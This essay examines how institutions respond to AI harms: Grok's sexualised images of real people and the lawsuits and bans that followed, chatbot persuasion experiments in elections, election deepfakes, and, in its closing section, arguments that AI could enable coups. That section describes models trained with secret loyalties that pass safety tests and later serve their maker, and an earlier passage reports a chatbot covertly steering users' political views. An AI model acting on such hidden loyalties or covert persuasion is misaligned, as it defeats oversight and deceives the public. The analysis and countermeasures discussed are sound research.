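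The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated millions of sexualised images of real people in the weeks after the launch. They included about 23,000 images of children in 11 days, a figure repeated in Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM*. Some countries' laws might not treat all of these as child sexual abuse material. In early January, Australia's online safety regulator had reviewed some reports for possible child exploitation, and none had yet met its legal threshold, according to *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026).

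Fontana and colleagues made a more careful estimate, but for a later period. They asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, but X refused. They instead used ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and they could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

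An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to request an intimate image of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without those, 1,469 remain, or 2.94 per cent.

The range from 2.94 to 3.05 per cent reflects only this doubt about consent and is not a margin of error. A single person did the final review, and three annotators who checked a sample of 200 conversations sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate. Images were missing from 1,436 conversations, and users or moderators may have deleted the worst ones. If all of these conversations had been abusive, the share would have been about 5.8 per cent.

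The figures of 53 per cent and 3 per cent do not show that abuse fell, because the first counts clothing and the second counts confirmed requests. The second study also began after X had restricted the feature, so it has no earlier period for comparison. The restrictions did not stop the abuse, since the study's sample alone contained about 41 confirmed cases a day.

### The first two weeks of January

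Reuters reported on 3 January that Grok was producing a "flood" of nearly nude images of real people. The table lists the main government responses that month and the latest known step in each. Most of the responses listed are from Hendrix and Jahangir's timeline.

| Date | Response | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| By 3 January | India's IT ministry demands a report on how X will prevent such images | Not fully satisfied with X's first reply on 8 January |
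| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026 | Formal investigation since 26 January, with no decision by early December |
| 10 January | Indonesia temporarily blocks Grok, the first country to do so | Summons X executives for talks |
| 11 January | Malaysia restricts access to Grok | Announces legal action against X and xAI on 13 January |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opens a formal investigation of X | Still open on 14 October, with no provisional finding |
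| 14 January | California's attorney general begins an investigation | No reported outcome; Virginia and Oregon sue on 23 November |

Other countries mostly relied on existing regulators. Canada's privacy commissioner, for example, extended an investigation of X to cover xAI. In Brazil, a consumer institute asked the government to suspend Grok.

On 9 January, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Politico found that these changes did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). According to an audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, the paid tier made money from image generation without removing the danger.

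The first restriction came on the day Ofcom had set as a deadline for X to explain itself. The second came after Indonesia, Malaysia and Britain had acted. So many governments, newspapers and campaigners were applying pressure at once that it is impossible to tell from the dates which of them persuaded the company.

### Investigations and lawsuits since January

By October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had found a fault, not directly related to the reports about Grok, that let some accounts without an age check see pornography, and X fixed it. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

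British law also left a large gap. Ofcom can act on images that users share with each other on X, but it said in February that it could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images (Ofcom, 2026). *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, 2026) reports that Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on that service's website in June. Since 6 February it has been a crime in Britain to create or request a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent. The government brought this offence forward after the scandal began.

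The EU had rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined the three annual risk reports that X had produced under the DSA and found that none assessed Grok. The law relied on X to decide what the reports covered. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission has shown that it can penalise X. In a separate case, it fined the company €120 million in late 2025 and accepted its proposed remedies in July 2026 (Lecourrier.vn, *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026).

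American states have relied on the courts. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two states filed the first state lawsuits over Grok's images on 23 November. The defendants include SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI. Both states argue that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. X's safety team replied that users had deliberately got around the protections and that the company had since tightened them.

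From 1 August, Minnesota prohibited websites and software developers from letting users create nudified images, with fines of $500,000, as reported in TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI sued on free speech grounds. A district judge refused to suspend the law, partly because the company had waited too long to ask. In early October a federal appeals court suspended it while the case continues, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

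### The EU ban on nudification apps

The DSA covers Grok when it operates inside X, but not a separate app whose only purpose is to undress people. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* gives this limit as a reason to turn to the EU's AI Act. On 7 May, EU lawmakers agreed on a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban also applies to companies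 that sell an AI system without reasonable measures to prevent such images. It could therefore cover a general chatbot like Grok, even though its developer intended it for other things.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon its ban on AI nudification took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The only one that seemed to have been shut down was governed by Estonian law. Together, the ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over 6 million of them from the EU.

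One afternoon is too short a test of a law, but the Estonian example fits a problem that British officials have described. Griffiths (2026, *Online Safety Act*), who heads Ofcom's online safety work, told a parliamentary committee in an October letter that fines are especially hard to collect from overseas sites with no British assets. A regulator may therefore have more power over Grok than over a small anonymous site, because Grok's owner has revenue and staff to protect. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta, which are easier to reach than the sites' owners, how they keep such tools from spreading.

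### Speed, appeal and remedies

Ministries and regulators that could block access themselves acted fastest. Indonesia blocked Grok one week after the Reuters report, and Malaysia followed the next day. At the estimated rate of 2,100 images of children a day, acting even a week sooner matters. But blocking Grok does not remove pictures already on X or stop someone abroad from using Grok to undress an Indonesian woman in a photo. It also cuts off lawful uses, such as checking facts.

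A quick block is better evidence of state capacity than of resilience, because a ministry that can block a chatbot in a week can also block a newspaper's website. The block is a sign of resilience if a court can review it and it ends once the danger has passed. Malaysia's regulator promised to restore access after X introduced effective safeguards, but its announcement alone does not show whether anyone could have forced the regulator to keep that promise.

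Britain's procedure gives the company much more protection. Ofcom must send X its provisional findings and consider the reply before it decides, and only a court can order internet providers to block the site. These protections slow the process. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later, but nine months after that it had not reached a provisional finding. Even an interim blocking order requires almost as much evidence as a full one, according to Griffiths.

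Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom order a company to take temporary action in urgent cases, within legal limits. This seems a sensible compromise, because the regulator could stop the feature within days and a court could then decide whether that was right. Such an order would also be narrower than a block, since the rest of the chatbot could keep working.

Prosecutors can punish users or the company. In January, Paris prosecutors opened an investigation and Malaysia's regulator said it would investigate individual users. Fontana and colleagues' results suggest that pursuing users could achieve more than one might expect, because just 170 people who made repeated requests accounted for 56 per cent of the confirmed cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20 per cent. But police would struggle to find all of the 669 other people who made one request each, particularly across borders. xAI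 itself has also pursued a user, suing a South Carolina man in July over images he had allegedly made with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*).

Private lawsuits offer victims the most direct route to compensation, but they are slow and draw further attention to the victims. A group of women is bringing a proposed class action against xAI in California. A federal judge let them keep their names secret because their fears of retaliation were reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. A judge later refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. In Britain, the MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok, which would protect other people as well. Neither case has yet reached a final judgment.

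The state lawsuits may help victims less than they appear to. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia wants restitution for consumers and up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, while Oregon's law allows up to $25,000. Penalties normally go to the state, and restitution for misled consumers might not reach someone who never used X but whose photograph was uploaded by a stranger.

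Most victims first need the picture to disappear. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl, alleges in a November lawsuit that she reported images of herself in early January and that X hid them from her while everyone else could still see them. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) notes that the allegations are unproven. They resemble the results of a 2024 experiment, cited by Fontana and colleagues, in which researchers reported images to X. After three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported for breach of copyright. Copyright law gave the platform a stronger reason to act than its own rules on abuse did.

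Minnesota's experience suggests that stronger courts don't always mean less harm. The appeals court stopped the government from enforcing a law that might violate the constitution, as independent courts are supposed to do, but for now its order also removes a protection for people in Minnesota. Institutional resilience includes the power to stop governments that go too far, and technology companies sometimes benefit from that power.

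### Protection from other countries' regulators

Institutions in one country can partly protect people in countries that lack them, because a company may respond to pressure from one government by changing its product for everyone. Running a single version is simpler, and a change that applied only in Britain would not stop someone elsewhere from using Grok to undress a British woman in a photo. When X limited Grok's image generation to paying users, the limit also applied to people whose governments had done nothing.

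C is a given in the equation for harm, but in this case a country's C depended partly on institutions in other countries. Suppose pressure from resilient countries makes a company halve its tool's capability everywhere, from 1 unit to 0.5. With the invented numbers used earlier, the added harm falls from 9.2 to 4.6 in the fragile society and from 2.8 to 1.4 in the resilient one. Harm falls more in the fragile society, even though its own institutions did nothing.

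This also misleads anyone who compares the two societies afterwards. The gap between them is now 3.2 units instead of 6.4, because the institutions protected people in both societies. A researcher who assumed that C was still 1 would estimate d at −4 instead of −8, and would conclude that good institutions protect people half as well as they do.

It is unclear whether X's second restriction applied worldwide. X's announcement, as Hendrix and Jahangir quote it, mentions no geographical limit. But IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X promised to stop the undressing of real people in jurisdictions where it is illegal. If that report is right, a country needed a law against such images to benefit, but perhaps not a regulator strong enough to enforce it. Ofcom did not demand a worldwide change. In its January announcement, reprinted in nen.press'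 *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, the regulator said that platforms could protect people in Britain without changing what users elsewhere see.

A country that relies on European rules for protection also has no say in which harms they cover. Al-Khatahtbeh says in her complaint that some of the images removed her hijab, and that this targeted her religious identity. A picture of a woman with her hair uncovered could endanger her in some communities, but the EU ban covers only intimate parts and sexual activity.

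A country without its own regulator also cannot prevent the EU's rules from weakening. Vergnolle writes that the American government is pressing the EU to enforce the DSA less strictly. If the EU gave in, people in such countries could lose protection too, even though they did not elect anyone involved in the decision.

### What figures by country would show

Indonesia's block, Ofcom's investigation and the American lawsuits show how institutions responded, but not how much harm people suffered in each country. A government may act quickly because many of its citizens were victims, because it dislikes pornography, or because an election is near. Counting complaints would not reliably measure the harm either, since Australians can report an image to a dedicated regulator and people in many other countries cannot. Catalogues of AI incidents have the same reporting bias.

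A proper comparison would need the number of images by both the victim's country and the requester's, and Fontana and colleagues give neither. The people their model identified most often included Indian actors, a Turkish media figure and a Korean pop singer, but famous people are easy to identify and do not represent victims in general. Private individuals made up about 23 per cent of the targets, but that figure is uncertain because the model classified people's public roles correctly only about half the time.

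To measure the damage, researchers would need to know how long each image stayed online and what happened to the person in it, as well as how many images there were. One woman may get an apology and have the image removed quickly, while another may lose her job or face violence from her family. If strong institutions reduce harm, they may do so largely by limiting these consequences rather than the number of images.

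Surveys could supply some of this information. A 2025 study by UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and INTERPOL covered 11 countries and estimated that 1 in 25 children had had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes, according to Child Helpline International. The study included deepfakes made with any tool, not just Grok. Researchers could use a similar survey to ask which tool made the picture, whether anyone removed it and what help the child received.

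X's records could probably provide the remaining information, including where requests came from and how quickly moderators acted. The European Commission's order to preserve documents on Grok expires at the end of December 2026 unless the Commission extends it.

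## AI-made deception and persuasion in elections

Political persuasion is easier to compare across countries than the harm from Grok's images, because researchers gave voters in several countries similar chatbots shortly before an election and measured how much the voters' views changed. The experiments show how strongly a chatbot can influence people when no institution steps in, which helps in judging elections where newspapers, police or judges did. A change of view is not necessarily harmful, since the voter may have learned something true.

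### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

*Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, reports experiments run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for one of them, chosen at random, and then rated their preference again. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, notes that all participants knew they were talking to an AI.

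Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion about policies instead of candidates in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, then compared their opinions with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. The table gives the average shift among participants who at first opposed the chatbot's position.

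| Country | Participants | Chatbot argued for | Shift among opponents (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | over 2,300 | Kamala Harris | 3.9 |
| United States | (same sample) | Donald Trump | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| Canada | 1,530 | Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre | about 10 |
| Poland | 2,118 | Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki | about 10 |
| Britain | 76,977 | a position on a policy | 15.2 |

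Waldron gives the pro-Trump chatbot's effect as 1.51 points, while Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* quotes a co-author, Gabriela Czarnek, who puts it at 2.3. Even the smaller figure is large for politics. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained after a month in the United States, and between 36 and 42 per cent in Britain.

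The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. When Lin and colleagues stopped the chatbot from citing facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland. In Britain, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But many of the claims were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those supporting their opponents.

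The false claims seem to be a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. Telling one model to make things up produced more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. If this holds generally, fact-checkers who caught every false claim would keep voters from being misinformed but might do little to reduce the chatbot's influence.

Disclosing that a chatbot is foreign may not make it much less persuasive. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested this with 403 American adults, who debated a chatbot that the researchers introduced as either American or Chinese. The Chinese label lowered one kind of trust before the conversation but did not make the chatbot's arguments less persuasive. The sample is too small to rule out a modest protective effect.

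*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behaviour too, which matters because opinions in a survey may not lead to action. Its 14,779 British participants could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, or donate to the organisation behind the petitions.

### Why Canadians and Poles moved more than Americans

Institutions probably explain little of the gap between the United States and the other countries. No reporter or judge could step in while a participant was talking to the chatbot, so institutions could have protected participants only beforehand, for example by leaving them better informed. That may have helped a little, since Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

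The pattern also conflicts with the best-known ranking of countries by their resistance to false stories. In *Resilience to Online Disinformation* (2020), Edda Humprecht, Frank Esser and Peter Van Aelst compared 18 Western democracies on seven conditions, including political polarisation, populist rhetoric, trust in news, the strength of public broadcasters and social media use. They placed Canada in a resilient group with northern and western European countries and the United States in a vulnerable one, yet chatbots moved Canadians two to six times as far as they moved Americans.

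This makes a country's score on the ranking a poor guide to what persuasive chatbots would do there, but it does not refute the ranking, which concerns how easily false stories spread through a country's media. A voter who rarely sees such stories may still change sides after a polite, detailed argument.

Americans may have moved least because they knew the candidates better. They had been arguing about Trump for nine years, whereas Carney had led his party for less than two months and Nawrocki was a historian who had never sat in parliament. Polarisation could also explain the difference, since committed partisans are hard to shift, but it fits less well because Poland is deeply polarised too and Poles moved about as far as Canadians.

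The best evidence for the familiarity explanation comes from inside the United States. Lin and colleagues also had about 500 people in Massachusetts talk to a chatbot about a state ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which produced their largest shift. National institutions were the same as in the US presidential experiment, but few voters can have had firm views on the measure. Party loyalties probably mattered less too, so the comparison does not fully separate familiarity from polarisation. The Americans in the presidential experiment also took part earlier, about two months before the election, whereas the Canadians and Poles took part in the last week or two before theirs.

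*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Lisa Oswald and colleagues, 2023) is much broader, covering 496 articles, and also found that older democracies are not always better protected. Studies often linked digital media to benefits such as higher political participation in autocracies and new democracies, but more often found falling trust and growing populism and polarisation in established democracies.

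Most of those articles report correlations, and researchers may look for different things in different places, such as protest in autocracies and populism in established democracies. Established democracies also have more trust to lose, and the study of 3G internet found that some loss of confidence in government is deserved. For these reasons, the review does not show that digital media did more harm in countries with stronger institutions.

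### The fake recording before Slovakia's election

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovaks voted, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with the journalist Monika Tódová about buying votes. Someone had used AI to imitate their voices. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and head of the Supreme Court, posted the recording on Telegram at 12:05.

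IPI, a press-freedom organisation, reconstructed what followed. Tódová's newspaper, Denník N, called the recording a hoax at 15:58, and the police issued a warning at 16:41. The news agency AFP, which fact-checks for Facebook's owner, Meta, published a full analysis at 21:51. The first correction came within four hours, despite a 48-hour ban on media coverage of the election.

By then the recording had spread widely. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) cites an AFP fact-checker's count of more than 100,000 views, plus 30,000 for one Instagram post. The recording got another 13,000 views on Harabin's Telegram channel. The most successful Facebook post came from Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, who left it up after Facebook labelled it false.

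Robert Fico's party, Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with almost 23 per cent of the vote, against just under 18 per cent for Progressive Slovakia. Some newspapers asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had decided. The five-point gap was about 150,000 votes out of roughly 3 million. To account for the whole gap, the recording would have had to move about 75,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, which is more than half the number of recorded views. That is very unlikely, although nobody counted views in private groups and emails, and a smaller effect is possible.

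De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, give other reasons for Fico's win. Exit polls had put Šimečka ahead, so the result looked like a sudden reversal, but many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and refused to answer them. Pro-Russian websites had been active for more than a decade. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. The recording matched what many people already believed, and a correction from the police or a liberal newspaper may not have convinced them.

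Slovak institutions exposed the fake quickly but did little afterwards. Investigators could not trace it beyond a private Telegram account, and in January 2024 a prosecutor declined to open a case. Politicians therefore have little reason to fear punishment for sharing the next fake. The press may also be weaker when the next one appears because, according to the International Press Institute, Fico's government has since dissolved the public broadcaster and replaced it with a more tightly controlled one.

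### Turkey's spliced video

When Turkey voted in May 2023, the government and its allies controlled most of the national news media. A week before the first round, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan showed a rally in Istanbul a video that seemed to link his opponent, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, to the PKK, a banned Kurdish armed group. Someone had joined a clip of a PKK commander to one of Kılıçdaroğlu's campaign videos, which required only ordinary editing software.

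Independent fact-checkers found within days that the video had been spliced, but they could not reach most viewers of pro-government television. Erdoğan later dismissed the question of whether it was a montage. He won the runoff with about 52 per cent of the vote, though nobody has shown how many votes the video changed.

The Turkish fake was cruder than the Slovak one, but the president himself presented it, and no state body corrected him. The Slovak recording came from fringe politicians, and the police publicly contradicted them. A captured press can therefore make a crude edit at least as useful as a convincing AI imitation. It also makes exposing a fake less effective, because the people who most need the correction may never hear it.

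### Romania's cancelled election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court let the result stand on 2 December, but four days later, with the runoff due that weekend, it cancelled the entire election. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) calls the ruling unprecedented in recent European constitutional history.

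In between, the president had declassified documents from the country's defence council. They described covert online campaigns, foreign interference and illegal campaign finance that had helped Georgescu, according to Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*. The court's ruling also mentioned artificial intelligence, but the documents mostly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, neither of which requires AI. It is unclear how much AI contributed, and nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed.

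Intelligence agencies exposed the operation, and their findings became public ten days after the first round. In late December, however, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the outgoing government, had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up promoting Georgescu.

### Whether the annulment protected the election

Elections are fair only if candidates compete under the same rules. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending, although others had paid to promote him. A fine months later would not have given his rivals a fair contest, and if the court had waited until after the runoff, it might have had to remove a sitting president. Because it acted sooner, the court could still return the decision to the voters.

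The rerun in May 2025 supports this defence because it gave voters a real choice. The governing parties' candidate did not reach the runoff, so the annulment did not simply keep them in power. George Simion, another nationalist, led the first round with about 41 per cent. Nicușor Dan, the independent mayor of Bucharest, then beat him in the runoff with almost 54 per cent, on a turnout of nearly 65 per cent.

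One objection to the ruling is that the judges discarded more than 9 million votes without showing that the online campaign had changed the result. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained "no concrete evidence" of Russian interference. The court had also reached the opposite decision only four days earlier. In March 2025 it upheld a decision to bar Georgescu from the rerun, so the 23 per cent of voters who had chosen him could not vote for him again.

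The ruling also sets a precedent under which a government with loyal judges and intelligence officers could use secret reports to cancel an election it expected to lose. After losing the rerun, Simion asked the court to annul that result too, for what he called the same reasons. The court refused, but the request shows how easily losing candidates can cite such a ruling to challenge their defeat. The original ruling also gave Georgescu's supporters a good reason to believe his claim that the system was against them.

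The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, set out standards for invalidating elections in January 2025. JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025) quotes the commission as writing that "the voters must trust that their vote is final". According to Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025), the commission said that the law should clearly state a court's power to annul an election, and that the court should specify the violations and the evidence and not rely solely on classified information.

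Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards* says that the Venice Commission did not judge the facts of the Romanian case. But APADOR-CH's *Venice Commission*, an analysis by a Romanian human rights group, concludes that the annulment violated several democratic standards. Table.Media's *Council of Europe cautiously criticizes annulment of election in Romania* (2025) reports that the European Court of Human Rights refused Georgescu's request for an injunction. The refusal does not mean the court found the annulment lawful.

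The public evidence favors the critics. Still, courts should not have to prove how many votes a campaign changed. Researchers have not managed to do that for Slovakia in three years, and Romania's judges had less than two weeks. Courts could instead ask whether a candidate's campaign seriously broke finance or disclosure rules, since auditors can determine this and publish their findings. Courts would still need to decide when a breach is serious enough to cancel a vote.

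Romania's case also suggests that stronger courts don't always make a country more resilient. Research on judicial independence mostly treats courts as a check on the executive, but the Romanian court overruled the voters, using information that the executive supplied. A court could use the same power to block a fraudulent result or to overturn a legitimate one. Whether that power protects people depends on limits on the court itself, such as clear laws and published evidence.

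### How much AI adds to older methods

The three elections are easier to compare side by side.

| Election | Part played by AI | Exposure | Effect on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, May 2023 | None in the spliced video | Fact-checkers, within days | None shown |
| Slovakia, September 2023 | Imitated two voices | Newspaper and police, within five hours | None shown |
| Romania, November 2024 | Unclear, probably small | Intelligence agencies, after ten days | None shown |

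Sceptics can point out that only the Slovak fake clearly depended on AI, and that a skilled impersonator might have made something similar. They also argue that better fakes matter little if few people see false stories. De Nadal and Jančárik doubt that the second argument holds in Slovakia, where low trust in the news pushes people towards other sources.

Chatbots pose a different problem because they can answer each voter's objections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

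This result partly supports the sceptics, since the AI seems to do what a good human persuader does, only faster and at greater length. But no campaign can hire enough champion debaters to talk to every undecided voter, and AI could make that kind of conversation cheap.

The main limit on chatbot persuasion is how many voters would talk to the chatbot. Nawrocki won Poland's 2025 runoff by about 1.8 points, so the result would have changed if about 0.9 per cent of voters had switched to his opponent. David Rand, a senior author of the persuasion studies, said that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland reported changing their voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. At that rate, a chatbot would have needed to talk to about 9 per cent of Polish voters just before the election. If only a third of the effect lasted a month, as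 in the United States, it would have needed to talk to about 27 per cent of them a month earlier. A rival chatbot could also cancel some of the effect.

An experiment during the 2026 American midterm campaign tested how often such conversations happen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

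The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval: −1.6 to 3.7).

Hidden persuasion failed partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions, but 40 per cent still never saw a mention. Those who did see one changed their views far less than people in the open conversation, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. The group also rated its chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

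Elections came up even less often, with about 0.7 per cent of conversations on the platform concerning the midterms. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for its chatbot Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51 per cent of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 per cent.

The experiment is strong evidence that a company could not easily swing an election by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions, though even a one-point effect could decide a close race. It is weaker evidence about what a company could do by training a model to be more persuasive. It also tested a single policy rather than a candidate, and did not measure whether AI affected the midterm results.

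The experiment also does not cover campaigns that start conversations with voters, for example by text message, whereas people usually have to raise politics with a general chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way exchanges with voters. Smaller developers could supply such systems too. In the British experiments, extra training raised the effect of a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, from about 6 points to about 9, at least as large as the effect of one version of GPT-4o.

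Institutions would find these private conversations harder to expose than a chatbot's hidden instructions. Auditors can ask a public chatbot the same questions every week and notice when its answers start to favour one side, as Velez and colleagues suggest. A text exchange between a campaign and one voter leaves no public copy, so reporters would have to find recipients willing to share their messages, or an election authority would need the legal power to demand the campaign's records.

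## When AI weakens or overwhelms the institutions

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies that treat institutions as fixed, but AI could weaken them by replacing the people who would have stopped an abuse by refusing to take part, or by creating more work than courts and agencies can handle. Some harms also start abroad or spread within hours, so even healthy institutions have no chance to act.

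### AI-enabled coups

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. About two and a half hours later, 190 lawmakers who had got into the building voted unanimously to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, the judges credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

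*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a handful of plotters, or even one, seize power without the help of soldiers and officials. Without AI, plotters need soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and any of them can refuse, warn the target or do the job badly. Plotters who expect this may never try. AI systems that could do the same jobs would remove this obstacle.

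Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state or senior commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey that person alone. This could be done without hacking if that person had the authority to buy the systems and nobody made the systems reject illegal orders. The head of an AI company could train models with a secret loyalty. These models would pass every safety test and later act for their maker once an army had deployed them. Or a few people in a company or government could keep exclusive access to models that are far better than anyone else's at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use these models to gain power until nobody could stop them.

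The argument depends on AI, including armed robots, that can do nearly everything soldiers and officials do. Nobody has staged such a coup, so the argument cannot be tested against past cases. Armies also buy equipment slowly and from several suppliers. A plotter who controls one service's drones may still face the other services.

Like soldiers, AI systems can refuse illegal orders, and developers can train them to reject an order to arrest a parliament. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, along with audits for secret loyalties and sharing the strongest systems among several independent bodies. Copies of one model will probably all respond to an illegal order in the same way, whereas soldiers may respond differently from one another. This would make a well-trained refusal hard to overcome and the lack of one disastrous. Checking whether an army's model will refuse requires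 inspectors whom the commander cannot dismiss.

### Whether such coups would come first in countries that import AI

A related argument is that AI-enabled coups would happen first in countries that use but don't build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An American company can obey every American law while a general elsewhere uses its product to help seize power. The importing country usually cannot inspect how the company trained the model, and it cannot easily stop using the model once its ministries depend on it. Coup methods that worked in these countries could later spread to the countries that build the models.

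Foreign companies have been involved in such power struggles before. In 1954 the CIA helped to overthrow Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, whose land reform had taken unused land from the United Fruit Company, an American firm that lobbied Washington against him. Historians disagree about how much the company mattered compared with American fear of communism. More recently, Huawei employees helped security forces in Uganda and Zambia, although those governments were already in power.

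The argument is most convincing when a ruler replaces police and soldiers with obedient machines, because weak courts and legislatures are unlikely to block the purchase. It is less convincing for plots that need an insider at the model's developer, because the leading developers are in the United States and China. But a developer could still hide a loyalty in a model and export it to a government that cannot detect the loyalty.

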